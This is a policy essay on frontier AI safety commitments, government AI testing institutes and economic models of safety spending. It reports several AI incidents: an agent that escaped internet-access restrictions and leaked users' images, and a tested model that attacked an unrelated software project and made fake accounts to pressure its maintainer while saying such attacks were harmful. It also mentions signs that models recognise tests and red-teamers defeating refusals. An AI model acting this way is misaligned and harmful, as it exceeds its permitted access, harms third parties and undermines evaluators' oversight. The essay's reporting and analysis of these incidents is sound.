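Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. UA.News (2026) notes in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* that this smaller-scale work will make up for some of the lost time.

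Both men could be right, because a company can lose valuable weeks against its rivals while barely delaying the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland's estimate depends on an uncertain model of how quickly AI will improve itself, and his group favours a much longer slowdown. The estimate also doesn't account for what Anthropic does with the time. The company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If this work prevented the theft of a dangerous model, it could matter far more than a delay of two or three days.

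No outsider can confirm the length of the delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The best evidence that the delay is real is the share prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. The filing also shows that the decision was at least five weeks old when Amodei presented it as a safety measure, but it doesn't show that he gave the wrong reason, since Anthropic also mentioned protecting the weights in the prospectus.

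### Fourteen days between models

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait, which the company calls an experiment, is meant to slow a cycle in which each new model helps build the next. Work on alignment, safety and security is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use.

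The wait may slow AI progress more than the training delay, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept the rule throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds a delay of 37 days to superintelligence. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent. The delay is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

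Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers even the general approach inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop. In his view, 14 days is like slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

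Anthropic decides when a model's training has ended, which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Each decision could shorten the wait in practice. If staff normally need a week to test a model before they use it for research, a 14-day rule adds only a week of delay.

Outsiders might be able to check the 14-day rule. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether the companies keep their safety commitments, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. TheZvi complains that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator could detect a breach of the rule by seeing which model runs each research job, but probably not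 by seeing only a selection of documents.

### Moving staff to safety

By the time of the essay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, many of them from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Glass.ai estimated in March that Anthropic had 119 safety staff. Even if the true number was twice that, adding 100 people would increase the safety workforce by about 40 percent.

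The transfers also take people away from making models more capable, so they could shift the balance between safety and capabilities work more than hiring the same number of people would. But Anthropic has not said how long the staff will stay or how many will work on each task. Security engineers who protect the weights do useful work, though it may have little to do with whether the model behaves well.

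### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published a statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. They proposed limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, which companies would relax as confidence in safety methods grew. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which seriously hurt its competitive position. The pause followed several security breaches, including one in which an AI agent got around restrictions on its internet access and caused a leak of users' images, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

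OpenAI did not make clear whether the pause was still in force, and it proposed no way to enforce the limits. It suggested setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from methods such as letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI's published results also rely on internal code, so others can't reproduce them.

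### Numbers without penalties

| Commitment | Number | Deadline | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute pledge (2023) | 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | July 2027 | None | None |
| Anthropic's promise to pause (2023, dropped in 2026) | None | None | Limited review of procedures | None |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | January 2027, which Anthropic can extend | None | Possible liability for misleading investors |
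| Anthropic's wait before capability research | 14 days | Restarts with each frontier model, with no end date for the experiment | Possible, if evaluators get enough access | None |
| Anthropic's staff transfers | More than 100, plus dozens already moved | None | None | None |
| OpenAI's pause in training (September 2026) | None | None | None | None |

Most of these commitments include an exact number, but it is of little use to outsiders who can't see the records behind it. Amodei accepts that voluntary promises are not enough, because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others kept their promises. He wants the main safeguards written into law.

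Under SB 53, California can already fine a large AI developer up to $1 million per violation if it breaks the safety framework it publishes under that law. The fine doesn't apply to a promise in an essay unless the company also writes it into the framework, and TheZvi notes that Anthropic keeps its legal framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The maximum fine is also tiny next to what Anthropic spends on compute, so even a promise in the framework would depend more on the company's concern for its reputation than on the fine.

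## Government institutes that test AI

A government needs people who can test AI models to check what companies say about them, and legal power to act on the results. Britain's AI Security Institute has more money than any similar public body, but it can't make a company hand over a model. The European Union can fine the largest companies billions of euros but has much less experience of testing. The American centre has little money and no authority of its own.

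| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Access to models | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025/26 (about $88 million) | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | Companies volunteer it | None over companies |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $10 million | Less than a third of the UK institute's | Companies volunteer it | None of its own |
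| EU AI Office | About €46.5 million at its launch in 2024 | More than 125, including lawyers and economists | The European Commission can demand it | The Commission can restrict models and fine companies |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Part of a state research institute's budget | About 30 planned | Companies volunteer it | None, but the science ministry can give orders |

### A well-funded institute in London

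Britain opened its institute in November 2023. The £66 million figure for its 2025/26 budget comes from the spending plans of DSIT (2025), the country's science and technology ministry until July 2026. Those plans allowed £60 million for each later year until 2030, which was meant only to maintain current work. With inflation at 2 percent a year, the final year's budget would buy about 16 percent less than the budget for 2025/26.

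The government has since promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement doesn't say over how many years, but if the Treasury spreads the money over three, the institute will have about £100 million a year in total. The institute also has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, mostly funded from other budgets.

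The institute is close to the centre of government too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports him.

### From access to published finding

Much of the institute's work is trying to make models misbehave. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four specialists trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They asked for the ingredients, and when the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm to try to get past the refusal. The time a team needs to do this is a rough measure of how good a model's safeguards are. The time needed to find a general method of defeating them rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according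 to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

In July 2026, the institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with access provided by Anthropic. The testers ran the model with its cybersecurity safeguards off and an internet connection on to see what it could do. It submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that the institute published a post about what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour". The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done this.

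In the replays, the model attacked just as often when the testers told it that the target was a real and unrelated person. This counts against the obvious explanation, that the model had mistaken the target for part of the exercise. Yet when the testers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. The institute published these results in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

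A questionnaire would have missed this, because the model's answers were often better than its behaviour. Finding the gap required a working model, computing power and people who could design the replays. But the institute exposed a stranger's project to attack, so more such testing needs better containment. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often but were more likely to say they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

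### When a company says no

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the next model in this series, on 1 September without first giving the institute access. According to ITPro, this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, although similar American organisations had access. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations.

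Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to other leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

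The interruption may have been short. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that by mid-October the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after working with the companies and the US government. Still, even with a budget of £66 million, the institute could not get access to a model that its developer and a foreign government wanted to withhold.

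The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the party for not having introduced a bill more than a year later. In October 2026 ministers were still examining stronger legal protections. At the end of November Burnham again asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent testing, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. A law could require testing before a model goes on sale in Britain, but a company could avoid the test by not selling the model there. British rules would therefore have less force over American developers than American rules would.

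### Ten million dollars in Washington

The American centre opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, dropping "safety" to emphasise innovation and technical standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years.

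The centre has some excellent staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the White House has sidelined it. In April 2026 officials removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports on several 2026 models list vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none from the American centre. This is only partial evidence of what the larger budget achieves, because the American centre may have reported its findings privately.

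In June the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which temporarily stopped foreigners from using them. The centre seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, but according to Transformer the test results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. No rule required the officials who could block a model to listen to the government's own experts who could judge it.

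In June the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, which would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that sum but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would have to do. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

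An authorisation only permits spending, and the centre gets the money when Congress passes a separate appropriations bill. The Senate's version for the Commerce Department, which includes the centre, was still a committee draft on 12 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*, 2026). The centre could therefore gain permanent legal status while its funding stays at $10 million.

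A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would strengthen and fund the centre and turn the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI development. In *The Flood*, Leicht considers the safety gains real and criticises advocacy groups for attacking the draft so fiercely. The groups call the exchange a gift to industry and expect a better offer later. Waiting makes sense if public concern about AI keeps growing, but it leaves the centre with its present budget in the meantime.

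### Fines in Europe and South Korea

The European Union has gone furthest in giving officials legal power. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, including risk assessments for the most powerful models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market.

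The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion, whereas California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

It is too early to judge how the Commission will use these powers. It also has to build expertise, and in 2025 it offered about €9 million in contracts for outside help with testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. That is nearly as much as the American centre's whole budget. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. A company might argue that this exemption covers a powerful model it uses only internally, even though some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

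South Korea has a weaker version of the same arrangement. Its AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute, studies and tests models. Under a law that took effect in January 2026, developers of the largest models must assess and reduce their risks, and the science ministry can order a company to comply. But the fine for ignoring an order is at most 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Even a daily fine of that size would be negligible for a large developer, so the law's main value for now may be the information it produces.

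### The Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration's newest AI body, the Super Intelligence Force, is a task force, not a regulator. An executive order on 29 September 2026 adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI, and President Trump named the force's leaders in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its first official meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The force's report to Trump is therefore due around 12 February 2027.

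At that meeting the force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. It also assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a system for companies to warn the government about break-ins, hacks and ways around their safeguards. Members discussed no new laws or rules, but Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force will examine whether to make these warnings compulsory.

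Even without a regulator, officials could use prompt warnings to alert other companies to the same weakness. But a company that fears bad publicity has reason to delay a voluntary report. The force's leaders have said they will not tolerate delays, without explaining how they would respond to one. Democrats in Congress have questioned whether the effort will produce any concrete protection. The force also works alongside an accord that AI executives signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding" and which includes assessments by outside auditors.

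Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies know their models best and could agree on technical standards faster than a legislature, but they could also choose standards they already meet.

Self-regulation has worked better when a government backed it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. A poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premium, and a federal regulator can shut the plant down. No comparable regulator would back the AI companies' body in the United States, although a European fine might serve some of the same purpose.

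### A comparison with aviation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation safety agency. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo independent tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or withdraw a model that failed. A public agency or private testers under government supervision could run the tests.

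The FAA spends more than $20 billion a year, mostly on air traffic control. Its aviation safety office, which certifies aircraft, inspects airlines and has the legal power to ground a fleet, employs more than 7,000 people and costs roughly $1.8 billion a year. That is about 20 times the budget of the British AI institute and 180 times that of the American centre.

Comparing AI testing institutes with the FAA exaggerates how far AI testing lags. The FAA oversees more than 200,000 aircraft, along with their pilots, mechanics and airlines, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. A public AI tester could therefore do its job with far fewer people. Industry also bears much of the cost of aviation safety. Manufacturers pay for test flights and airlines pay for maintenance and training, just as AI companies pay for their own safety teams.

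A larger difference is that aviation regulators know which failures to look for. Investigators have studied a century of crashes, often with recordings from the aircraft, and regulators have written rules based on the findings. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate the failure rate by testing parts and calculating how often several would fail together.

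Nobody can do the same for an AI model that might deceive its testers. The British institute wrote to Burnham on 29 November that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. An AI regulator with the FAA's budget and powers could block a model that failed a test, but it could not certify that a model was safe because it passed. It would also have to work much faster, since a new type of airliner can take five to nine years to certify, while leading AI companies release new models every few months.

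### Objections to rapid expansion

Amodei makes a good case against regulating too early. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures and incidents. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, especially because of what recent models can do in cyberattacks.

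That argument is stronger for cyberattacks, which have already happened, than for a loss of control on a scale nobody has seen. But it is about rules, and a government can pay for testing before it writes any. The Mythos 5 test helps show what a useful rule would have to cover, such as a model's actions as well as its answers. Funding testers early therefore reduces the danger of bad rules.

A bigger agency may also end up serving the companies it oversees. Those companies have the models and much of the expertise, and industry's share of AI witnesses at congressional hearings rose from 13 percent in 2017 to 37 percent in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Staff who rely on those credits may hesitate to offend the donors. Amodei's plan could also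 help Anthropic, because a rich company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a new competitor can, though the computing threshold would exempt most small companies.

Aviation shows that even a well-funded regulator can depend on the companies it oversees. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, and it had approved Boeing's 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation blamed Boeing for withholding information and the FAA for weak oversight. But a regulator without enough experts of its own has to rely even more on the company's, so the case strengthens the argument for public expertise more than it weakens it. Guaranteed access and independent funding would also help, because testers who need a company's goodwill to see its next model have a reason to soften their criticism of the current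 one.

The shortage of experts is harder to fix. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, told Congress that the people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in private companies. Donor-funded groups also compete for them. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's former chief scientist, now leads Resolution, whose $160 million grant is nearly twice the institute's yearly budget. When Burnham broke up the science ministry, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that reorganisation can also drive experts out, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

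If the American centre's budget rose tenfold in one year, it might hire weaker staff or take people away from good safety work elsewhere. Neither problem rules out a smaller increase. If each tester cost $400,000 a year, including computing power, the extra $10 million in Obernolte's bill would pay for 25 people. Britain has already recruited more than 100, partly by offering early access to important models and influence over government decisions. Kratsios favours short "tours of duty" for industry specialists, which would bring in current knowledge but also people who expect to return to the companies they are testing.

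## Calculations of how much should be spent

Governments already decide how much to spend to save a life when they set rules for cars, factories and air pollution. Economists have applied the same method to the danger from AI, and their answers range from nothing to more than a fifth of national income. Nobody has measured how much risk the spending would remove, and different assumptions about this account for most of the difference.

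### $100,000 a person

The best-known calculation is by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the value of a statistical life, the amount a government considers worth spending to prevent one expected death. American agencies set this at about $10 million. Jones supposes that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone within two decades.

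1. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million, or $100,000, to each person.
2. Gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's yearly output, is about $85,000 per person in the United States. The $100,000 is therefore more than a full year's output.
3. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, which is 5.9 percent of GDP. Jones rounds this to 5 percent.

The result is the most that Americans should pay to remove the whole risk. They should pay less to remove only part of it. The calculation counts only people alive now, so anyone who also cares about future generations would pay more.

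Jones compares this sum with what Americans gave up during COVID-19. The disease carried about a 0.3 percent risk of death, and the United States lost nearly 4 percent of its GDP as people avoided shops, travel and work. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so he suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that Americans would be willing to give up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid all of the pandemic's deaths.

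The 4 percent loss was about $3,400 per person. At $10 million a life, the loss was worth bearing if it lowered the average person's chance of dying by 0.034 percentage points, about a ninth of the 0.3 percent risk. That seems plausible for a disease that spreads by contact, because staying at home directly prevents infections. Nobody knows of an AI safety measure with such a direct effect. Jones warns that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

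### Jones's model

To allow for spending that removes only part of the risk, Jones builds a model of a typical person who can either consume more now or improve the odds of surviving. The person chooses safety spending *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

- *y* is income, and *c* is what remains for consumption after safety spending.
- *u*(*c*) is utility, the satisfaction the person gets from consumption.
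- *δ*(*x*) is the chance of extinction, which falls as spending rises.
- *V* is the utility of the rest of the person's life, if there is no extinction.
- *β* is a number slightly below 1 that gives later satisfaction less weight.

Spending is at its best level when one more dollar for safety would cost as much satisfaction as it gains:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Here *u*′(*c*) is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption, and −*δ*′(*x*) is the amount of risk that one more dollar removes. Dividing both sides by *u*′(*c*) gives the usual test, that the last dollar spent should prevent one dollar of expected harm. The harm is the loss of the person's remaining life, valued in dollars.

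Jones also writes the condition in terms of *s*, the share of income that goes to safety:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The symbol *η* is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and *v* is the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If that life is valued at $10 million and a year's consumption is $56,000, *v* is about 180. Jones thinks *η* is plausibly at least 0.01. For a 1 percent risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018. He concludes that spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP could be optimal.

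A full solution requires a formula for how risk responds to money. Jones uses this one:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αNx)

The risk without any spending is *δ*₀, and *φ* is the fraction of it that money could remove. *N* is the number of people paying, and *α* sets how quickly the risk falls as they spend more. Jones chooses *α* based on *ξ*, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on safety. In his baseline, *δ*₀ is 1 percent, *φ* and *ξ* are both one half, and the danger arrives after ten years. Spending a year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and no amount of money could lower it below 0.5 percent.

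With these values, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Recommended share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
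| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the recommended budget, because a smaller sum then removes most of the removable risk. This happens in the case where spending a year's GDP removes 80 percent of that risk.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In 33 percent of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Allowing an initial risk of up to 10 percent raised the average to 20.7 percent of GDP and cut the share of runs in which the best amount was zero to 13 percent. In an interview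 with Gilson (2026), Jones put the minimum at 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

### An error in the units

The model's recommended spending is too high for its own assumptions. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. The cost is more than three times the benefit, yet the recommended spending is more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade.

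The cause is that Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but treats the cost of ten years of spending as if it fell in a single year. Counting all ten years of cost has the same effect on his equations as dividing the value of life by ten. Jones repeated this mismatch in slides from August 2025. His simple calculation is unaffected because it correctly spreads the $100,000 over 20 years.

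With consistent units, optimal spending in the baseline model is zero for a 1 percent risk. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk passes about 2.4 percent, and the optimal amount is 8.3 percent of GDP a year for a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent for a 10 percent risk. Those are large risks, but the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave median answers of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Ord's estimate for AI is also 10 percent.

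The recommendation to spend nothing on a 1 percent risk depends heavily on the assumed curve relating spending to risk reduction, and more than one curve looks reasonable. In Jones's formula, the first billion dollars does hardly any more good than the hundredth, although a young field should have some cheap and useful projects that nobody has tried. His shorter formula, with *η* fixed at 0.01, assumes that the earliest dollars do the most good. After the same correction for ten years of spending, it recommends spending about 0.18 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $50 billion, on the same 1 percent risk.

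### Prevention for people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a conclusion similar to Jones's without a model of consumption. They use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to regulations, and cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI.

A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for the next century are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade if spread evenly. A catastrophe of this size would kill at least five-ninths of a population of 9 billion, so the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

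Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that searches wastewater for new germs, and research on AI safety. They assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, then value that reduction:

1. The average American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points (five-ninths of 0.1).
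2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and loses 7 percent of its value for each year of waiting, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package passes the test even with these cautious choices, and about 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans alive now. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that figure, a more typical value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The margin is narrower under a different method that values a year of healthy life at $100,000, a type of standard common in medicine. The 0.1-point reduction is then worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs.

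In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley avoid arguing from the trillions of people who might live in the future. Many voters do not think it would be a great moral loss if those people never existed. The argument could also justify almost any sacrifice, including deep cuts to pensions and medical care, for a tiny reduction in extinction risk, and no democratic government could sustain such a policy. Shulman and Thornley believe ordinary cost-benefit analysis would fund most of the best measures without this argument.

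The argument is strongest for pandemics, because it does not rely on forecasting anything unprecedented. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics this bad have struck about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent about one in five to achieve that reduction.

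There is no such record for AI, and AI safety and governance account for only about $10 billion of the package. Under the same cautious assumptions, this spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000. But the calculation supports a budget of about $1 billion a year, far below the hundreds of billions that Jones recommends.

### A third of the research budget

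Other proposals set a share for safety instead of a fixed sum. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Its 25 authors include the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two winners of the Turing Award for work on neural networks. Hinton later told CBS News that companies should give safety research about a third of their computing power. None of the companies CBS asked would say how much they gave.

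The paper does not calculate the one-third figure. It describes the share as comparable to spending on capabilities and justifies it by the size of the stakes and the small amount of work done so far. It acknowledges uncertainty about whether technical research can solve the main problems in time. Its definition of the work is also broad, including reducing bias and defending against AI-enabled attacks as well as understanding how models reach their answers and testing them for dangerous abilities. A company could therefore approach one-third partly by relabelling research it already does.

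If a company must spend one-third of its research budget on safety, its safety spending grows with the company, but the right amount of safety research may have little to do with the size of that budget. If the company doubled its spending on capability research without creating new dangers, the rule would double its safety budget for no good reason. If a cheap new method made models much more dangerous, the rule would add almost nothing to the safety budget.

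The AI Futures Project goes much further. In its example, companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research with published results, which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The main purpose is to slow development, and the minimum for customers would let companies keep earning money. Companies could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to outside charities.

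The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capability research. Auditors would check whether the published work was useful before the government raised the minimum to 25 percent. Publication makes the rule easier to enforce but could make the research less useful, because a company may not want to test safety methods on its best model if publishing the experiment would reveal how the model works.

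The AI Futures Project does not consider fixed shares the best long-term policy. Fixed shares would gain most of the extra time while models were still relatively weak, but extra time is more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and can also help with safety research. The group would prefer that the government limit risk directly, with independent assessors estimating how much risk each company creates. In an example based on its own judgement, the group puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75 percent if development proceeds at full speed and about 40 percent if risk is limited.

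### Taking compute from customers or from research

More compute for safety has to come from some other use. Gan models a company that at first gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The model covers the 18 months between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. Gan assumes that the company's compute doubles every six months and that the chance of losing control of AI is 75 percent, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project.

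In the model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, and the danger at each moment is multiplied by e^(−S). Half of the learning comes from work that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so tripling the share raises the total rate of learning by only about 37 percent.

A regulator then moves compute to safety under two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no stage of progress can arrive more than 12 months late.

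| Policy | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share, taken from customers | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Larger share early on, taken from customers | More than a third at first, later 5% | 51.0% |
| Best policy tested that may also slow research | Varies | 50.1% to 51.0% |

Early safety research lowers every later danger, and customers lose less than they would from later research because there is less compute and the models are weaker. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a policy of early research lowers it to about 14 percent.

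Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the chips that become free once the research is finished. In the baseline, it is better to take compute from customers than from research if customers could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute once the research is finished. Below that share, some compute should come from research too.

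This answer reverses under some realistic assumptions. If capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute at the start, the extra safety compute should come from research, no matter how much compute customers could use later. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, and concludes that the extra safety compute should come from research. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so research alone may be below 64 percent.

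Gan set the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40 percent, matching the AI Futures Project's illustration. The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends on that assumption, so it is not evidence that safety research works that well. The model also covers only one company, does not show how rivals would respond, and measures customers' losses by an index instead of in dollars. It is more useful for comparing ways to allocate compute than for predicting how much risk would remain.

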